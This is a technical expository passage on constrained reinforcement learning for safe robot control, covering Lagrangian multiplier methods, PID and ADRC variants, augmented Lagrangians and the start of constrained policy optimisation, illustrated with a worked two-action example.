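# Constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning, and how it fails under external disturbances

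## Reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error while limiting the harm it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent, perhaps a simulated robot or the controller of a car, tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second number, the cost, which marks unsafe events such as a collision or speeding. Designers then train the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below a set limit. This is still the field's working formulation, and recent training methods such as *SGPC* (2026) start from it.

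The limit applies to the expected cost in one environment, called the nominal environment, which is usually the simulator in which the agent trained. A disturbance is any influence, such as a gust of wind, a faulty sensor or a heavier load, that is absent from the nominal environment and changes what the agent observes, what its actions do or how the state evolves. An agent that stays within the limit in the simulator may exceed it under a disturbance.

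### States, policies and values

At each step the environment is in some state $s$, which for a walking robot consists of the positions and velocities of its parts. The agent takes an action $a$, such as applying a set of torques to the joints. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and in practice a neural network computes it. Training changes the policy but not the transition kernel $P(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

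A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. Its discounted return is the sum of the rewards along it, with the reward at step $t$, written $R_t$, multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies a little below 1. The score of a policy is its expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\right]$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state, so it is worth making more likely.

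One more quantity records where a policy spends its time. If $p_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$, the discounted state distribution is

$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\left(p_0^\pi(s)+\gamma\,p_1^\pi(s)+\gamma^2 p_2^\pi(s)+\cdots\right)$$

and it permits an exact comparison of two policies, written here as a sum for simplicity:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi'}(s)\,\pi'(a|s)}{1-\gamma}\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

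The gain from switching to $\pi'$ is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states $\pi'$ visits and the actions it takes. This average is hard to estimate before running $\pi'$, because it depends on which states $\pi'$ would visit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

States, actions, reward, kernel, starting distribution and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $C$ and a cost limit $d$ (the plain letter, without a superscript, is always the limit). The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same formula as $J(\pi)$ with $C$ in place of $R$, and the problem is

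$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. Costs also have their own value, action-value and advantage functions, $V_C^\pi$, $Q_C^\pi$ and $A_C^\pi$.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) point out in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that linear programming finds the best policy when there are few states and the kernel is known. The simple humanoid robot that Achiam and colleagues trained has a state of 102 numbers and an action of 10. For a robot like this, the designer instead has to improve a neural network step by step from sampled experience.

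The theory mostly uses discounted costs, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate the undiscounted total cost per episode. The two totals can differ greatly in long episodes. At $\gamma=0.995$, a collision at step 500 adds only about 0.08 times as much to the discounted total as a collision at the start. A limit of 25 on the discounted total is therefore a different constraint from a limit of 25 on the undiscounted total.

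### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe event is simpler than setting a constraint, but an agent can still earn more reward by behaving unsafely. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

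Ray and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, and that a fixed penalty that produces a safe final policy still does not ensure safety during training. Achiam and colleagues ran into the first difficulty with a four-legged robot called the ant. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot learned to collect reward but incurred massive costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to collect reward.

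Critics object that constraints do not remove the problem of specifying safe behaviour, because someone must still write the cost function, and a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent that meets its limit. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is assembling. Even if they are right, this does not fully answer the objection, because a limit controls only what the cost signal records.

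### A problem with two actions

A very small example shows what a limit does to the best policy. Each episode consists of one choice. "Fast" earns reward 1 and has an accident with probability 0.1, while "slow" earns 0.4 and never has one. Each accident costs 1, and the limit is 0.05 expected accidents per episode. If $p$ is the probability of choosing "fast", then

$$J=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.4=0.4+0.6p,\qquad J_C=0.1p$$

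Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy uses the largest $p$ the limit allows. The limit $0.1p\le 0.05$ means $p\le 0.5$, so the best policy picks "fast" half the time and gets an average reward of 0.7.

Without randomising, the designer must either always choose "fast", which earns 1 at twice the permitted accident rate, or always choose "slow", which earns 0.4 and causes no accidents. A fixed penalty for accidents does not make the even split the unique best choice, because one action scores higher than the other at every penalty size except one, where they tie.

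This is true beyond the example. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that, under standard continuity conditions, there is a best policy that applies the same rule at every step, but notes that this rule must in general be allowed to randomise. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state case in which the best policy is random for almost every starting distribution and changes with that distribution. Without a constraint, a single policy is best from every state. A limit on total cost links the states, because cost incurred in one leaves less of the limit for the others.

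For many continuous problems, however, deterministic policies are enough. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), this holds if neither the starting distribution nor the transition kernel concentrates probability on a single state. Roughly speaking, variation in the state can then replace random choice, with the policy going fast in some states and slow in others that hardly differ from them. Some users also prefer a deterministic policy even where a random one would perform somewhat better. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) cites medical decision-making as a field where the deterministic policy may be more acceptable.

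### Trust regions and clipping

The constrained training methods mostly extend two algorithms that know nothing of cost. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), dealt with the snag in the comparison formula by averaging over the states of the current policy $\pi_k$, for which data exist, in place of those of its successor. The substitution is accurate for small changes of policy and deteriorates as the change grows. They proved that the true return is at least this estimate minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they coincide.)

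The penalty has the coefficient $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. At $\gamma=0.995$ that is about 159,000 times $\epsilon$, which would permit only minute steps. So the practical algorithm drops the penalty and caps the average divergence:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

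The trust region is the set of policies within $\delta$ of the current policy $\pi_k$, close enough for estimates from data collected with $\pi_k$ to be reliable. Achiam and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01. To find the update, TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, aims at the same caution with simpler computation. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the sampled action under the new policy, with network parameters $\theta$, divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

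$$\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is now a small setting, typically 0.2. When an action has turned out well, raising its probability beyond 1.2 times the old value brings no further credit. When it has turned out badly, there is none for pushing the ratio below 0.8. Taking the minimum means that changes for the worse still count in full.

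Clipping greatly improved average performance on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one robot.

Either algorithm can serve as the base for a constrained method. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built every constrained method in its benchmark on TRPO, so that differences in the results would come from how each method handles cost.

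### Two test tasks

In the circle task the agent earns reward for running fast around a large circle but must stay within a narrower strip. Achiam and colleagues used the reward

$$R(s)=\frac{v^{\top}[-y,x]}{1+\left|\,\lVert[x,y]\rVert_2-\rho\,\right|}$$

where $v$ is the velocity, $[x,y]$ the position and $\rho$ the radius of the circle. The numerator grows with speed around the centre, and the denominator grows with distance from the circle. The cost is 1 at every step on which $|x|$ exceeds a boundary, and 0 otherwise. For the ant the radius was 10, the boundary 3 and the cost limit 10. No physical wall stands at the boundary, so the cost alone tells the agent where it is, and the best permitted path runs along the edges of the strip. Later versions vary the details: *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) puts the boundaries at ±0.7, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in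 *Safety-Gymnasium*, attach the cost to crossing the boundary from inside to outside.

Reward and cost conflict more directly in velocity-limited running. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes a version in which a robot earns reward for staying upright and for speed, minus a penalty for the torque it applies. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it exceeds a speed threshold. The usual limit is 25 per episode, so the robot may exceed the threshold on an average of 25 steps per episode.

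*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) sets the speed threshold at half the top speed that unconstrained PPO reaches after a million training steps. The thresholds in *V-OCBF* (2025) range from 0.2282 for a swimming robot to 3.2096 for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. Because the cost is either 0 or 1, a robot slightly over the threshold incurs the same cost as one moving twice as fast.

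Unconstrained training exceeds the limit in these tasks. Achiam and colleagues ran plain TRPO on theirs to confirm this, because a task where the highest-reward policy already stays within the limit would not test the constraint.

### During training, at convergence and in deployment

A claim that a method "satisfies its constraint" may mean that every policy during training met the limit, that the final policy meets it in the nominal environment, or that the final policy will still meet it wherever it is deployed.

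A learner can converge to the best policy within the limit and still exceed the limit during training. Suppose that a learner in the two-action problem chooses "fast" throughout its first 1,000 episodes and then settles on the even split, which is the best policy. By then it has caused about 100 accidents, where the limit allowed 50. Achiam and colleagues saw something similar in the ant on the circle task. Under a method that adapts its penalty gradually, the ant roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then its cost rose sharply. That method usually reached a feasible policy in the end.

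For this reason, Ray and colleagues report the cost of the final policy separately from the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at most $d$, the average cost per training episode was within the limit. They concede that the cost rate can hide large swings, because a run that alternates between safe and dangerous policies may have the same rate as a steady one.

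A policy that meets the limit in training can still break it at deployment, because $J_C(\pi)$ depends on the transition kernel as well as on the policy. The accident probability of 0.1 is a property of the environment, so a disturbance that raises it breaks the limit even though the policy has not changed. Violations during training matter on a physical robot because they can injure people. In a simulator they hurt nobody, so what matters is whether the finished policy stays within its limit once deployed.

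Standard benchmarks provide little evidence on that last point. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, which prevents an agent from memorising one route. But the training and evaluation layouts come from the same distribution, and Ray and colleagues left it to others to hold out a separate test set.

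## Lagrangian methods: a penalty that adapts during training

Lagrangian methods penalise cost and adjust the size of the penalty during training. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the cost limit and shrinks while the agent is below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) calls this perhaps the most commonly used approach to constrained reinforcement learning.

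### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian puts reward and excess cost into one objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price, in reward, of one unit of expected cost. For each policy, consider the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without end. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest value is simply $J(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda=0$. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

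$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda)$$

Lagrangian methods reverse the order and solve the dual problem:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ g(\lambda),\qquad g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is easier because, with $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R-\lambda C$. The function $g$ also has only one variable for each constraint, and it is convex because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines in $\lambda$, one for each policy.

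Where a single policy $\pi_\lambda$ is best, the slope of $g$ is $d-J_C(\pi_\lambda)$. Moving downhill with step size $\eta$ gives the multiplier update:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\left(J_C(\pi_k)-d\right)\right)$$

### The price of an accident in the two-action problem

In the problem with the actions "fast" and "slow", where $p$ is the probability of "fast", the Lagrangian is

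$$L=0.4+0.6p-\lambda(0.1p-0.05)=0.4+0.05\lambda+(0.6-0.1\lambda)\,p$$

The factor in front of $p$ is positive when $\lambda$ is below 6, so the best policy always goes fast and $g(\lambda)=1-0.05\lambda$. The factor is negative when $\lambda$ is above 6, so the best policy always goes slow and $g(\lambda)=0.4+0.05\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=6$, where $g$ has its minimum of 0.7. At this value of $\lambda$, the reward for going fast after the penalty is $1-6\times 0.1=0.4$, the same as for going slow.

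The minimum equals the reward of the even split, which is the best policy within the limit. The multiplier also gives the reward gained per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit by 0.01 lets $p$ rise by 0.1, which adds 0.06 to the reward, or 6 per unit of cost.

### Why reversing the order loses nothing

In any constrained problem, $g(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the best reward within the limit, since a policy that meets the limit has $L\ge J$. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of $g$ and that best reward. Many non-convex problems have a positive gap. Constrained reinforcement learning looks like one of them, because changing the action in one state changes which states come later, so $J$ is not concave in the policy.

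Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is nevertheless zero, including for continuous states and actions. They assume bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that stays strictly below every limit. (No policy can do that when the limit is zero and costs are never negative, so the theorem does not cover such problems.)

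Their proof replaces the policy with the frequencies of the state-action pairs it visits, $\rho^\pi(s,a)=d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)$. Written as a sum for simplicity, the expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

and $J_C$ has the same form. Both are linear in $\rho$. The set of achievable frequencies is also convex: for any weighted average of two achievable $\rho$, there is a single policy that produces it, namely the one that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. So if one policy earns 1 at a cost of 0.1 and another earns 0.4 at no cost, some policy earns 0.7 at a cost of 0.05. It follows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, and this concavity closes the gap.

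A neural network cannot represent every policy, so the duality gap can widen a little. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap by a multiple of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the network's action probabilities can be from those of the policy it approximates. At $\gamma=0.995$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies $\epsilon$ by 200. They acknowledge that $\epsilon$ need not be small, because the usual networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the action distribution. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the inner problem exactly, and it widened as they made the policy coarser, until the agent could no longer learn the task.

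The theorem applies to a single fixed transition kernel. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a duality gap appears when the kernel is uncertain.

### What happens to the individual policies

Zero duality gap means that the primal and dual optimal values agree, but it does not guarantee that the policies produced during training are good. At $\lambda=6$, the correct multiplier, every value of $p$ maximises the Lagrangian, so maximising it does not favour the even split over always going fast.

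Suppose $\eta=2$, $\lambda$ starts at 0.05, and the learner finds the best policy for each $\lambda$. Going fast exceeds the limit by 0.05, so each update adds 0.1 to the multiplier. The first 60 policies all go fast, until $\lambda$ reaches 6.05. The next policy goes slow, which takes $\lambda$ back to 5.95, and fast and slow policies then alternate forever. Their averages are right, with 0.05 accidents and a reward of 0.7 per episode, but half of the policies have twice the permitted accident rate.

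A real learner needs time to change its behaviour, which makes the swings larger. If the policy switches ten updates late, the multiplier climbs to about 7 and then falls to about 5, and the unsafe policies come in runs of 20.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) analyses this behaviour for long-run averages. It proves that an agent meets its constraints on average over time, with probability one, if it keeps updating its multiplier as it acts and always follows the best policy for the current value. The agent's reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof does not cover stopping the updates at some point and deploying the policy from that moment.

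Their example has three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and as much of the remaining time as possible in the third. When both multipliers equal 1, all policies score the same, and at other values the best policies break a requirement. When a standard method trained the policy in small gradient steps, the behaviour switched about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed the critical value.

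Averaging all the policies would solve the problem in principle, but storing the whole sequence is impractical, and averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average the policies they compute. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the multiplier as an extra input, train the policy for many multiplier values, and keep updating the multiplier after training. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met every requirement. Most Lagrangian methods discard the multiplier when training ends, so the finished policy has no penalty that could rise if its cost rose in deployment.

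### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

Solving the inner problem completely for every multiplier would take far too long, so practical methods alternate between small updates to the policy and to the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimisation for the policy updates. The settings below come from *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025).

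1. The agent runs the current policy for 20,000 steps and records the state, action, reward and cost at each one. The average total cost per episode is the estimate of $J_C$.
2. Two networks, the critics, learn to predict future reward and future cost. Comparing their predictions with what followed each action gives an estimated reward advantage $\hat A$ and cost advantage $\hat A_C$.
3. The algorithm combines the two:

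$$\hat A_\lambda=\frac{\hat A-\lambda\hat A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

4. PPO updates the policy with its clipped objective, using $\hat A_\lambda$ where it would normally use $\hat A$.
5. The multiplier moves by $\eta$ times the excess cost. With $\eta=0.035$, a limit of 25 and an average cost of 60, the formula adds 1.225.

An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5 has a combined advantage of 0.75 at $\lambda=1$, so PPO makes it more likely. At $\lambda=6$, its combined advantage is about −0.14, so PPO makes it less likely.

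Stooke and colleagues divide by $1+\lambda$ because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large policy updates. They keep the critics separate because $\lambda$ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on $R-\lambda C$ would be out of date after every change. Implementations differ in detail. Theirs updates the multiplier before the policy and clips the reward and cost terms separately.

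The two parts of the algorithm may also measure cost differently. The cost critic in these settings discounts with $\gamma=0.99$, whereas Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier using the undiscounted cost per episode. The policy then learns which actions to avoid from the discounted estimate, while the undiscounted total determines how heavily cost is weighted.

### Two related algorithms

Much of the current practice follows *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor. It trains a single critic on the penalised reward. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. This separation supports the convergence proof because the penalty stays almost constant while the policy learns. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier also makes training less safe, since training can produce many policies that violate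 the constraints before the penalty takes full effect.

The same work gives another reason against a fixed penalty. Returns grow as an agent learns, so a penalty that suits a trained agent may far outweigh the returns of a new one. The new agent then optimises only for the constraint and settles early on a poor policy. Penalties also transferred badly between robots, because agents with high returns need larger penalties to stay within the limit than agents with low returns.

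SAC-Lagrangian starts from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores old experience and reuses it many times. SAC learns the action-value function $Q$ and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The constrained version learns a second function $Q_C$ and chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)-\lambda Q_C(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the value of randomness. The multiplier rule stays the same. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, lists versions for SAC, TRPO, PPO and three other algorithms.

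Lagrangian methods that reuse old data still need careful tuning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that raising the multiplier's learning rate in such a method could degrade performance dramatically, and it recommends a rate far below the policy's learning rate. The effect was worse when a network predicted a separate multiplier for each state.

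### Oscillation as a control problem

The multiplier update adds up past violations, making the correction proportional to the accumulated error. Control engineers call this integral control. It reacts late because the multiplier keeps rising as long as cost exceeds the limit, and peaks only when cost has fallen back to the limit. By then the penalty is too large, so cost drops below the limit and must stay there for some time before the multiplier returns to its proper value. Stooke and colleagues observed the resulting oscillation in training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

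The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. If the policy parameters $\theta$ follow the gradient of $L$ in continuous time while $\lambda$ grows at the rate $\alpha(J_C-d)$, then

$$\ddot\theta+A\dot\theta+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\,\nabla J_C=0,\qquad A=-\nabla^2J+\lambda\nabla^2J_C$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. In the two-action problem, $J$ and $J_C$ are linear in the parameter $p$, so $A$ is zero. Without friction, $p$ oscillates around 0.5 and never settles.

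Stooke and colleagues add friction by changing the multiplier rule. Their PID Lagrangian method computes

$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\right)$$

from three quantities. The proportional part uses the current excess, $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$. The integral part uses the running total $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$, as before. The derivative part uses the latest increase in cost, $\partial_k=\max(0,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores decreases, because there is no reason to resist them.

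A proportional term with strength $\beta$ adds the positive semidefinite matrix $\beta\,\nabla J_C\nabla J_C^{\top}$ to the friction matrix. In the two-action problem, this damps the endless swing, and $p$ settles at 0.5 with $\lambda=6$. The integral term is still necessary because a proportional term alone would vanish as cost reached the limit, where the penalty has to be 6.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most environments under the plain method. They varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude for a four-legged robot walking to goals among hazards. A larger $K_I$ removed the oscillation, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding $K_P=0.25$ or $K_P=1$ removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of $K_I$ while reward stayed high. In a related task, the derivative term kept the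 cost from overshooting its limit.

These extra settings also need tuning. Ji and colleagues warn that setting $K_P$ too high makes the multiplier oscillate, and setting $K_D$ too high makes it sensitive to noise.

### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses phase lag, the delay between a rise in cost and the multiplier's response. The method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the unknown influences on a system and cancels them.

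Their method first replaces the fixed limit with a moving target $r$. The target starts at the current cost and approaches $d$ smoothly:

$$\ddot r=-2c\,\dot r-c^2(r-d)$$

where $c$ sets the speed. Early in training the agent may therefore exceed the true limit without facing an abrupt penalty. An observer, which here is a small running calculation, estimates how changes in the policy and noise in the measurements are moving the cost. With $e=J_C-r$, observer gain $\omega$ and control gains $k_p$ and $k_d$, the multiplier becomes

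$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\int e\,dt-\ddot r$$

The first three terms are again proportional, derivative and integral control, now measured against the moving target. Zhang and colleagues show that PID Lagrangian methods are a special case. They also prove that, for a large enough $\omega$, their method estimates the unknown influences with less error and less lag than integral control does. They model training as a simple second-order system and compare their method only with integral control, so the proof does not establish an advantage over a well-tuned PID rule.

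The experiments include PID. The table gives the percentage of constraint violations during training on two simulated vehicle tasks, pushing an object and reaching goals. Like SAC, the DDPG and TD3 algorithms reuse stored experience.

| Base algorithm | Task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | CarPush | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 |
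| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | CarPush | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but its rates still range from 29% to 71%, and on RacecarGoal the gains with DDPG and TD3 are small. For finished PPO policies on a swimming robot, replacing PID with ADRC reduced the violation rate from 28.0% to 14.2%, at almost the same reward. With TRPO, the rate fell from 37.9% to 12.2% and the reward rose.

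The method's violation rate depends heavily on its settings. With PPO on RacecarGoal, it was 20% at $k_p=0.01$ and 70% at $k_p=1$. Zhang and colleagues still describe the method as robust to its settings, because every value they tried beat the plain and PID versions in the same comparison.

The "disturbances" that this method cancels arise inside training, from the changing policy and noisy cost estimates. The method does not expose the agent to wind, faulty sensors or altered dynamics, so a steadier multiplier in the simulator is no evidence that the finished policy would withstand them.

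### Augmented Lagrangians

Another remedy changes the objective and can leave the multiplier rule alone. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost. With $\phi(\pi)=J_C(\pi)-d$, it is

$$L_\beta(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\phi(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{2}\max\left(0,\phi(\pi)\right)^2$$

The further a policy exceeds the limit, the more each additional unit of cost subtracts from the objective. In the two-action problem with $\beta=100$ and $\lambda=5$, the best policy goes fast with probability $p=0.6$, whereas under the plain Lagrangian it would always go fast. As $\lambda$ approaches 6 from below, the best $p$ falls smoothly towards 0.5, and the updates shrink with the excess. If noise pushes $\lambda$ above 6, the best policy still jumps to always going slow, because the squared penalty applies only to excess cost.

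The multiplier is still necessary because, with $\lambda=0$ and $\beta=1{,}000$, the best policy causes 0.056 accidents per episode. This is still above the limit of 0.05, and no finite $\beta$ would bring the rate down to exactly 0.05.

Dai and colleagues brought this idea to PPO in 2023 as augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO). Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, drop the additional relaxation variables that APPO uses and move the multiplier more slowly than the policy. They show that a finite $\beta$ is enough: near the right multipliers, a policy that meets the limits and at which $L_\beta$ is stationary also satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the original problem. Their multiplier update contains one more term:

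$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,\phi(\pi_k)+k_d\left(J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\right)\right)$$

They call this momentum. But over many updates, the changes in cost add up to the current cost minus the initial cost, so the term acts much like the proportional control of Stooke and colleagues.

The convergence theorem is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that the idealised training process eventually settles only at stationary points that meet the limits, which rules out a permanent cycle in advance. The practical evidence is more encouraging. Ding and colleagues report better reward and more precise constraint satisfaction than comparable methods on simulated robots. They also moved a policy directly from simulation to a physical gear-assembly task, where it succeeded more often and with lower peak contact forces.

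### How sensitive training is to the multiplier

Spoor and colleagues tested how much the multiplier matters by training PPO with about 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ on each of four navigation tasks, with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25. Reward and cost both depended strongly on $\lambda$, and reward fell once $\lambda$ exceeded its best value. The best value followed no simple rule across tasks, rising with difficulty over the first three and then dropping on the hardest.

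*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar spread. The agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return with fixed multipliers of up to 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and for the half-cheetah, and 30 for the ant.

Part of this variation comes only from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the two-action problem by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the right multiplier from 6 to 60. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, and obtained nearly identical learning curves when they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Spoor and colleagues did not rescale, which they name as a limitation.

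In the comparison, the plain automatic update rule matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two. Its training was riskier, because the agent pursued reward first and corrected its cost afterwards, whereas agents with a fixed multiplier improved more gradually.

The same experiments suggest that PID control may not work on every task. After the agent first reached the limit, the share of violating steps was lower with proportional control on the circle task (17.3%, down from 44.7%) and a pushing task (2.2%, down from 20.8%), but slightly higher on a button-pressing task (26.6%, up from 24.4%). On the goal task, the agent never reached the limit.

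Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ with no derivative term, so their results contradict those of Stooke and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The experiment is better evidence that PID control needs tuning than that it does not work. With equal gains, the accumulated violations soon outweigh the current one, so the proportional term had little influence. The integral gain was also 350 times smaller than the step size of the plain rule, so the multiplier may have grown too slowly, which could explain the failure on the goal task.

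Spoor and colleagues also question whether smooth training should be the aim. Lagrangian methods approach the limit only in the long run, so a designer who trains in a simulator could accept the oscillation, save many policies along the way and deploy the best one that met the limit. This is sensible, but the chosen policy needs a fresh test. Each policy's cost estimate is noisy, so picking the highest reward among those that appear to meet the limit favours policies whose estimated cost was low by luck.

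## Constrained policy optimisation: enforcing the limit inside each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) predicts the cost of each policy update before making it, and takes only those predicted to stay within the limit. Lagrangian methods correct the policy after its cost has risen, whereas CPO tries to keep every policy in training within or near the limit. Achiam and colleagues built it in 2017 as an extension of TRPO, and researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026).

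### How much an update can change the cost

The formula that compares the returns of two policies works for cost as well, with the cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ in place of $A^\pi$. It averages over the states that the new policy $\pi'$ would visit, and running $\pi'$ to find them could itself be unsafe. CPO therefore does what TRPO does for reward and averages the cost advantage over the states of the current policy $\pi$. The result is the surrogate cost, an estimate of the new policy's cost that needs only current data. Written as a sum for simplicity, it is

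$$S_\pi(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s)\,\pi'(a|s)}{1-\gamma}\,A_C^\pi(s,a)$$

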